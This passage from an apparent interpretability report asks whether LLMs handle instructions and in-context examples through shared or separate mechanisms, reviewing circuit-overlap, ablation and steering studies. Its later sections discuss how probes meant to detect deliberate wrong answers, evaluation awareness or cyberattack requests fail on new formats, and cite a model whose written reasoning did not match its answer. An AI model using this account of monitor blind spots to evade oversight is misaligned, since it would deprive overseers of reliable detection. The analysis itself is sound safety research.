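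### An invented model with 30 heads

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 attention heads do all the relevant work in a model:

| Job | Heads | Needed for examples | Needed for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading examples | 10 | yes | no |
| Reading instructions | 10 | no | yes |
| Holding the task | 5 | yes | yes |
| Retrieving the answer | 5 | yes | yes |

Each kind of prompt has a circuit of 20 heads, and 10 of those heads are in both circuits. Three researchers now study the model:

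- One uses a test that detects only reading heads. The two lists have no heads in common, so the overlap is 0%.
- Another looks for heads that name the task. The same five heads turn up for both kinds of prompt, so the overlap is 100%.
- The last one fits masks. Silencing the ten heads that read examples breaks example prompts and leaves instructions intact, and silencing the ten that read instructions does the reverse. This is a clean double dissociation.

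Each researcher has measured something real, but none has found that half of each circuit is shared. Actual tests separate the two kinds of heads less cleanly. Restoring head outputs probably picks up some heads that hold the task and some that read the prompt, which would produce a partial overlap like the one Davidson and colleagues found.

The cut-off matters as well. Imagine a better test that ranks every head correctly by its importance for each kind of prompt, with the shared heads in the same order in both rankings. The overlap still depends on how many heads the researcher keeps, and on which heads happen to be the most important:

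| Heads kept | Overlap if reading heads rank first | Overlap if shared heads rank first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 15 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |

Only a cut-off of 20, the true size of each circuit, gives the right answer in both columns, but nobody knows the true size in a real model. A fixed cut-off is also stricter in a larger model. The top 20 heads are 3.0% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B but only 2.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, which may partly explain why Davidson and colleagues found seven shared heads in the first and four in the second. A graph of overlap at every cut-off, next to the overlap expected by chance, would be more informative than the overlap at a single cut-off.

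The invented model shows that all three results could hold in one network, but it isn't evidence that Llama works this way. Researchers could check by applying the methods to the same model. If that model works like the invented one, masks that make it fail on only one kind of prompt should leave the heads that identify the task mostly intact, and turning off those heads should make it fail on both kinds. Neither Nam and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report the results needed to test these predictions.

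### Many circuits for one behaviour

The invented model has exactly one circuit for each kind of prompt, but a real model may have many. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can complete sentences like "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with everything outside it set to zero.

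Twenty circuits from searches with the penalty had 11 connections in common. When the searches had no penalty and differed only in their random starting points, 20 circuits still had only 20 connections in common, so the penalty accounts for little of the variation among circuits.

Chen and colleagues trace this variety to the way components add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose six components contribute 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 towards the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total reaches 4. The pair 3 and 1 is enough, and so is the pair 2 and 2, although the pairs have no component in common. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the model, so many different sets will reach almost the same total. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that contributions add roughly linearly.

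Low overlap between the circuits for instructions and for examples does not by itself show that the mechanisms are separate, because a search could return quite different circuits even if the model handled both in the same way. We first need to know how much two circuits for the *same* kind of prompt overlap. That overlap may also be low, since few heads kept the same role when Nam and colleagues repeated their fits on a single task.

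The 4.1% figure measures overlap in connections, however, and the overlap in heads is probably much higher. The smallest GPT-2 has only 144 attention heads, so two circuits with more than 1,100 connections each could share many heads but connect them differently.

The 96 shared connections may also matter more than their number suggests. They are about twice as many as chance would produce. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though the second circuit lost only those 96 connections. Either those 96 were crucial, or connections outside both circuits interfered.

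A later result makes the first explanation more likely. Chen and colleagues found a chain of three connections that produced the right name 86.7% of the time by itself, and removing those three from their circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%. An overlap figure weights every component equally, so it can be tiny even when the shared part is essential.

### What does removing a head remove?

Two studies can ablate the same head but remove different information, depending on the ablation method. Suppose a head outputs (3, 1) when the model names the capital of Egypt and (3, −1) when it names the capital of Japan. The first number marks the task and the second marks the country. Zero ablation replaces both outputs with (0, 0), which removes the task and the country. Mean ablation, with the average taken over prompts about capitals, replaces them with (3, 0), which removes the country but keeps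 the task.

A head that holds the task could therefore look essential under zero ablation and useless under this kind of mean ablation. Averaging over many different tasks would remove more of the task signal. Zeroing can exaggerate a head's importance, because it also removes any constant output that later layers rely on. The masks that Nam and colleagues fitted scale outputs towards zero, so they may make some heads look more necessary than they are.

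Chen and colleagues show that this choice can have a large effect. They used ACDC, an automated method that tests connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, and varied only the order in which it considered the heads within each layer. When ACDC replaced a connection's activity with activity from an altered prompt, the circuits had 353 connections on average, and 29% of the connections that appeared in at least one run appeared in every run. With zero ablation and the same threshold, the average rose to 2,195 connections and the share found in every run fell to 4%.

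The results also depend on what the search is designed to preserve. With another method, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.34 when the circuit had to reproduce the model's full output probabilities, but 0.06 when it only had to get the right answer. Nam and colleagues fitted their masks only to right answers, which probably leaves more room for different masks to produce the same answers.

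Compensation also makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove parts of a model. Later layers can make up for a missing one, and GPT-2 has backup heads that stay largely inactive until a researcher removes the heads that normally supply the name. If the five heads that hold the task in the invented model had backups, silencing those five would harm neither kind of prompt, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't need a shared task representation.

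The three-connection chain shows how removing one part at a time can mislead. Cutting any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A single cut breaks the chain, so the model must have had another way to reach the answer, and the second cut must have damaged that too. Nam and colleagues use a mask that adjusts every head together, which can turn off a head and its backup at once, so their method has an advantage here over ablating heads one at a time.

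But compensation does affect what we can conclude from the ability that survives. If the model still translates on instruction after a mask has broken example prompts, it can follow the instruction without the silenced heads. It may normally use some of them, though, and fall back on other heads when they are gone. Similarly, Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, but they tested each circuit with the rest of the network switched off. This shows that each circuit is sufficient, but not that the intact model relies on it.

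### Comparing the damage with random ablations

If removing ten heads ruins a model's answers, those heads may be specific to the task, or removing almost any ten may have a similar effect. To find out which, researchers remove other sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers, and compare the results. This comparison allowed Yin and Steinhardt to conclude that induction heads matter little for learning from examples in larger models.

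Park and colleagues show why such controls are necessary. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off new reasoning heads made the model solve only one fewer problem in a maths competition, but switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced its scores on the competition and three other tests to zero. The trivia heads are unlikely to be specialised for competition maths, but the model may need them to produce any sensible answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off trivia heads raised the same maths score from 40% to 50%.

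In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) formally required random controls. In each test, Xu grouped heads that tended to attend to the same inputs, removed one group, and compared the damage with that from removing each of five random sets of the same size. In OLMo 1B, removing a group of five heads in the first layer raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets of five heads from that layer. In a related model, OLMoE, a grouping that had passed a statistical test failed this one because removing the heads improved the model's predictions.

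Five controls are too few for much confidence. By luck alone, removing a group would do more damage than removing any of the five random sets one time in six. The choice of measure can also hide damage. In Pythia 1B, the effect of removing one group barely stood out from the controls when measured by the loss, but was far outside their range when measured by the score of the correct token. Xu suggests that other parts of the model partly made up for the group's removal.

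Comparisons of instructions with examples need stricter controls. Davidson and colleagues compared their function vectors with vectors from the heads with the weakest and the most harmful effects, but heads chosen for having no effect should be expected to do nothing. Random heads from the same layers would be a harder test. Nam and colleagues could test their masks by shuffling the gate values among the heads in each layer and measuring performance on both kinds of prompt again. If shuffled masks usually hurt example prompts more than instructions, part of the original split would come from long prompts being easier to disrupt.

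Another option is to group the heads without either kind of prompt. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) did this from the model's weights alone, by calculating how strongly each component's output feeds into later components' inputs. One of the resulting groups contained all five known induction heads, and removing it reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%. Testing such groups on both instructions and examples would be fairer than testing heads that a researcher or optimiser chose for their effect on one of the two.

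### Two impairments without two modules

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about how much a double dissociation proves. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that researchers usually infer from it only the "relative functional independence" of two brain areas, and that even this inference has traditionally relied on the disputed assumption that the mind consists of modules.

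The best-known counterexample is the network in *Double dissociation without modularity*, where damage could impair reading of either concrete or abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains why. The network used both feed-forward and recurrent connections (which loop back) for every word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impaired abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more.

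The same could happen with instructions and examples. Suppose that a model has two groups of heads, P and Q, and answers correctly if their contributions add up to at least 6. These numbers are again invented:

| | P contributes | Q contributes | With P silenced | With Q silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompt | 7 | 4 | 4, wrong | 7, right |
| Instruction prompt | 4 | 7 | 7, right | 4, wrong |

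The double dissociation is perfect, even though every head in this model contributes under both kinds of prompt. The 30-head model showed the same pattern of impairments, but its circuits shared only half their heads. We therefore cannot tell from the pattern alone which kind of model we have.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* raises a different objection. It presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the extremes of a bell curve. If we damaged 1,000 copies of such a network at random, the gap between its scores on two tasks would vary between copies. The gap would favour the first task by more than two standard deviations in about 23 copies, and the second task by more than two in about 23 others. Anyone who reported only one copy from each extreme would appear to have found two mechanisms.

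An optimiser that searches for a split will select these extremes. But a split that arose by chance on five tasks should not reappear on a sixth. The masks that Nam and colleagues fitted carried over to translation and the past tense in both directions, so this objection is weaker against them than the one about P and Q.

Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of the mind, and that each case needs judging on its merits. But he adds that even a single dissociation can count against a specific theory. For example, some people with dyslexia can read most whole words but have difficulty with made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

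If instructions and examples both needed exactly the same heads, no mask could break one and spare the other. Some masks did this for translation and the past tense, so for those tasks we can reject the idea that both kinds of prompt fully depend on one set of heads from the first layer to the last. This does not rule out the model with groups P and Q, in which neither kind of prompt needs all the heads it uses. Nor does it contradict Yang and colleagues, who argue only that the two kinds of prompt lead to a shared representation of the task.

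## What does the answer change about predicting a model's behaviour?

If instructions and examples produce the same task representation, a safeguard that works on one kind of prompt has a good chance of working on the other. If each has its own mechanism, developers need to build and test safeguards for both. However, the two possibilities lead to similar predictions about the model's answers.

### Predictions of the two answers

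The two mechanisms could be separable at some steps and not at others, so the table uses a strong definition of separability, in which the two routes stay separate until the model produces its answer.

| Prediction | Separate routes | Shared representation | Do both predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can succeed with one kind of prompt and fail with the other | Yes, if one route fails | Yes, if one prompt produces a weaker signal | Yes |
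| Giving an instruction and examples together helps | Yes, because either route can supply the task | Yes, because both strengthen one signal | Yes |
| An instruction and examples that conflict will compete | Yes, at the output | Yes, within the representation | Yes |
| Prompts of both kinds succeed equally often when their task signals are equally strong | No reason to expect it | Yes | No |
| Contrary examples weaken the internal signal for the instructed task | No | Yes | No |
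| A monitor built on one kind of prompt detects the task in the other | Probably not | Yes, if it reads the shared signal | No |
| Subtracting a steering vector built on one kind of prompt suppresses the task in the other | Probably not | Yes, if the vector contains the shared signal | No |

Both answers predict everything in the first three rows, so we can't use those observations to decide between them. This is partly why the gains from adding both function vectors did so little to settle the question. Yang and colleagues found that a model's correct answers are associated with stronger task signals, which bears on the fourth row, but they did not compare instructions and examples at matched signal strengths.

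### An instruction against a run of contrary answers

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured whether a model follows an instruction or a pattern when the two conflict. In one test, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert a series of questions answered with "EU", as though the model had written those answers, and ask one more question to see which answer the model gives.

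They tested 13 models with 1 to 50 consecutive earlier turns that went against the instruction. Of the 16 instructions, five asked for a fixed phrase and eight for a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The other three were used in follow-up tests on only three models.

With fixed phrases, the models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% (Qwen3 235B) to 99% (Llama 3.3 70B). Four models followed it 50% of the time or less after a single contrary turn. With tasks, the range was narrower, from 4% to 70%. Scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability did not correlate significantly with robustness when fixed phrases were used.

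Several things made models more robust:

- **Reasoning before answering.** On tasks, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 70B's from 4% to 60%.
- **Preference training.** It raised OLMo 3.1 32B's rate on tasks from 4% to 22%, and later reinforcement learning added nothing.
- **Agreeable content.** Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions that fitted its trained values or the facts, such as "The earth is round", but only 6% of those that did not.
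- **Knowing about the insertion.** Five of six models did better when the prompt explained that the earlier replies were not their own.

Camassa and Shiller give most weight to another factor, the variety of the replies. Unlike fixed phrases, tasks require the model to read the question, and the replies vary. To separate these two differences, one follow-up test asked for a one-word classification of each question, and the others asked for a few sentences about a random animal or place, whatever the question.

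| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts (two versions) | 40%, 42% | 79%, 94% | 51%, 73% |
| Tasks (average) | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 support the conclusion that variety matters more than reading the question, but Llama's show the opposite pattern. Llama scored 51% and 73% in the follow-up, which the paper describes as near the ceiling, but both scores are far below the 99% it reached with a fixed word.

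Camassa and Shiller suggest an explanation in which induction heads copy a repeated phrase easily, while function vectors support varied replies, but this is speculation because they did not look inside any of the models. A run of "EU" also tests copying more than in-context learning as this report defines it, because the model can continue the run without inferring any relation between questions and answers. The translation tests come closer to testing in-context learning in that sense.

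Testing a model's behaviour is more reliable than asking the model to predict it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow fixed-phrase instructions 14% of the time, but it followed them 93% of the time.

### One belief or two mechanisms?

A sudden switch from the instruction to the pattern looks like one mechanism overpowering another, but a single mechanism can produce the same curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's choice between two behaviours as a belief that evidence updates. If $c$ is the target behaviour, $c'$ the alternative and $x$ the examples, then

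$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the model's initial preference, which steering shifts, and the second is the evidence from the examples. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, while steering the model at varying strengths. The fitted equation predicted the answer probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98.

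We can extend this to a conflict with an instruction, using invented numbers. Suppose the instruction adds 3 to the log-odds of answering "USA" and each "EU" turn subtracts 0.5. (This simplifies the fitted model, in which later examples count for less than earlier ones.) The probability of "USA" is then 88% after two "EU" turns, 50% after six and 12% after ten.

These probabilities could come from one component that weighs all the evidence, or from two unconnected groups of heads, one adding 3 to the score of "USA" relative to "EU" and the other subtracting 0.5 for each turn. The model's output depends only on the total, so both produce the same behaviour. The good fit that Bigelow and colleagues found is therefore compatible with both answers. They also compared examples with steering, not with written instructions.

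Behaviour can still count against the simplest version of separate routes, in which each input adds a fixed amount to each answer's score. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered word pairs. In their example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, such instructions raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

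Adding one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", restored the preference for "mouse". Without the instruction, such sentences had almost no effect. The sentence's effect therefore depends on the instruction, perhaps because the sentence cancels the instruction. Even cancellation requires the two inputs to interact before the final scores, but they could interact anywhere in the network, so this does not show that the same heads read both.

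A better test would track the internal signals as turns that contradict the instruction accumulate. Suppose the instruction is to translate into Russian, but the earlier replies are in French. The signal for "Russian" should weaken as the signal for "French" grows if the two share a representation, but should stay strong and be overridden only at the output if they use separate routes. Each added turn both strengthens the French pattern and moves the instruction further back, so the test would need a control with unrelated turns of the same length. The experiment by Camassa and Shiller has the same problem, because longer runs confound these two effects.

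### Getting a model to use what it already represents

Examples may also help in a way that has little to do with identifying the task. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a random walk over it, a list in which each fruit is a neighbour of the one before. A few pairs of fruits then specified a move, such as two steps to the right, and the model had to apply that move to another fruit. (The researchers specified the move with pairs because "right" has no fixed meaning on a grid that can be rotated.)

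Models were poor at this until the researchers put complete worked cases before the test, each with its own arrangement of fruits, random walk and pairs. Accuracy then rose in nine models from seven families. To find out why, the researchers looked inside the models:

1. They trained linear probes to recover which fruits were neighbours. The probes did about equally well with no worked cases and with 32, so the cases had not given the model a better map of the grid.
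2. They tested probes trained with one number of cases on activity recorded with another. These often failed, especially between no cases and several. The map had moved to different directions in the model's activity.
3. They removed the map from the activity and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. The extra damage was greater with worked cases, so the model was relying on the map more.

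Part of the improvement came simply from elimination. On a 16-fruit grid, the pairs and the query rule out 13 fruits, which leaves three to guess from. Worked cases taught the models to eliminate those 13, and shuffling the walk, which destroys the map, reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy only slightly. Elimination doesn't explain all of the improvement, because when models chose one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more than a third of the time, which is better than guessing. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed OpenAI model, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 cases and did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled.

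This suggests another reason why combining an instruction with examples might help. The model may already represent the instructed task but make little use of that representation, and examples may increase that use without adding information about the task. Matsutani and colleagues did not test this with verbal instructions. If the effect also occurs with them, the examples should be complete cases, because worked cases that contained only the walk or only the pairs helped much less than whole ones. For instance, to get a model to apply written rules to a document, it would be better to include another document with its correct edits than a list of edits alone.

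### A detector trained only on example prompts

Imagine a developer who wants to detect when a model is giving wrong answers on purpose. The developer trains a linear probe to distinguish example prompts with false answers ("Japan: Lima; France: Oslo; Egypt:") from ordinary questions. Suppose that the model's activity has three entries, one for the task of answering falsely and one for each layout:

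| Prompt | False-answer task | Example layout | Instruction layout | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with false answers | 1 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Ordinary question | 0 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| "Answer every question incorrectly" | 1 | 0 | 3 | no |
| Examples with true answers | 0 | 3 | 0 | no |

The probe learns to separate the two kinds of training prompt by layout because that is the easiest way. It therefore misses the instruction to answer incorrectly and flags a harmless list of capitals, even though the model represents the task in the same way for instructions and examples. Adding examples with true answers to the training data would force the probe to use the first entry, which represents the task, and it would then catch the instruction too. If instructions and examples didn't share that entry, adding these examples would not help the probe catch the instruction, and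 the developer would need instruction prompts in the training data.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) documents a real case of this failure. Researchers had used probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with benchmark questions and real chat messages, then rewrote chat messages in the format of a benchmark. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on both formats for both categories mislabelled only 7.2%.

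A probe's failure on a new format is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the model may contain a shared signal that the probe never learned to use. Devbunova tested the improved probe only on the same kinds of data it was trained on, so a third format would be a harder test.

Instructions can also change the signal that a probe detects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that instructions to judge whether statements are true changed the directions that probes use to separate true statements from false ones. In some cases, these instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to factual recall.

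Developers should train detectors on both instructions and examples, whether or not the mechanisms are separable, and test them on formats left out of the training. If instructions and examples share a representation, fewer formats might be enough.

### Steering across formats

Steering raises a similar problem. If a developer subtracts a vector built from example prompts to stop a model from doing a task, a user might still get the model to do it with an instruction. This depends on how much of the vector is a signal that examples and instructions share.

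Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, including ones with instructions and ones with examples. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. They may share a component that produces the effect, or the model may respond to several different directions. Comparing the directions of two vectors therefore won't show whether instructions and examples work through separable mechanisms.

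A steering vector's effect can depend as much on the setting as on the vector's source. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors tuned in one setting often behaved differently when the model summarised text or wrote emails. Vectors for second-person narration and for adding headers lost much of their effect, while the effect of a vector for tweet style grew stronger. Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors are less sensitive to format than function vectors, but steer less strongly when the formats match.

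### Longer conversations and stronger models

The percentages of shared heads found in small models may not hold in much larger ones, but the practical warnings have broader support. Camassa and Shiller found conflicts between instructions and patterns in models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, though the strongest current models are newer and may resist better. Their conversations were also artificial because the model had not written its own earlier replies, as it would in ordinary use. When it does write them, the pattern they form supports the instructions if the model has followed them from the start, but works against them if it has failed to a few times.

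Detectors have similar trouble in a production model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. A new way of combining token scores helped with length, but broad reliability also required varied training data, and conversations with several turns remained difficult. When a probe was uncertain, which happened less than 10% of the time, the researchers passed the input to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

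A monitor that reads a single token could miss what the model will do later in a long answer. Li and colleagues found that activity copied from one token usually carried only the first part of a task with several parts. This problem doesn't show up in tasks with one-word answers.

Models that reason in writing may also blur the distinction between instructions and examples. Given "Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris; Egypt:", such a model can write "the user wants the capital" and then follow its own description. Its written reasoning would then describe the task in much the same way for both kinds of prompt, even if the model processed them by separate mechanisms. A monitor could read that description, but the answer may not match it. In one of Camassa and Shiller's tests, Hermes-4 70B reasoned that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU".
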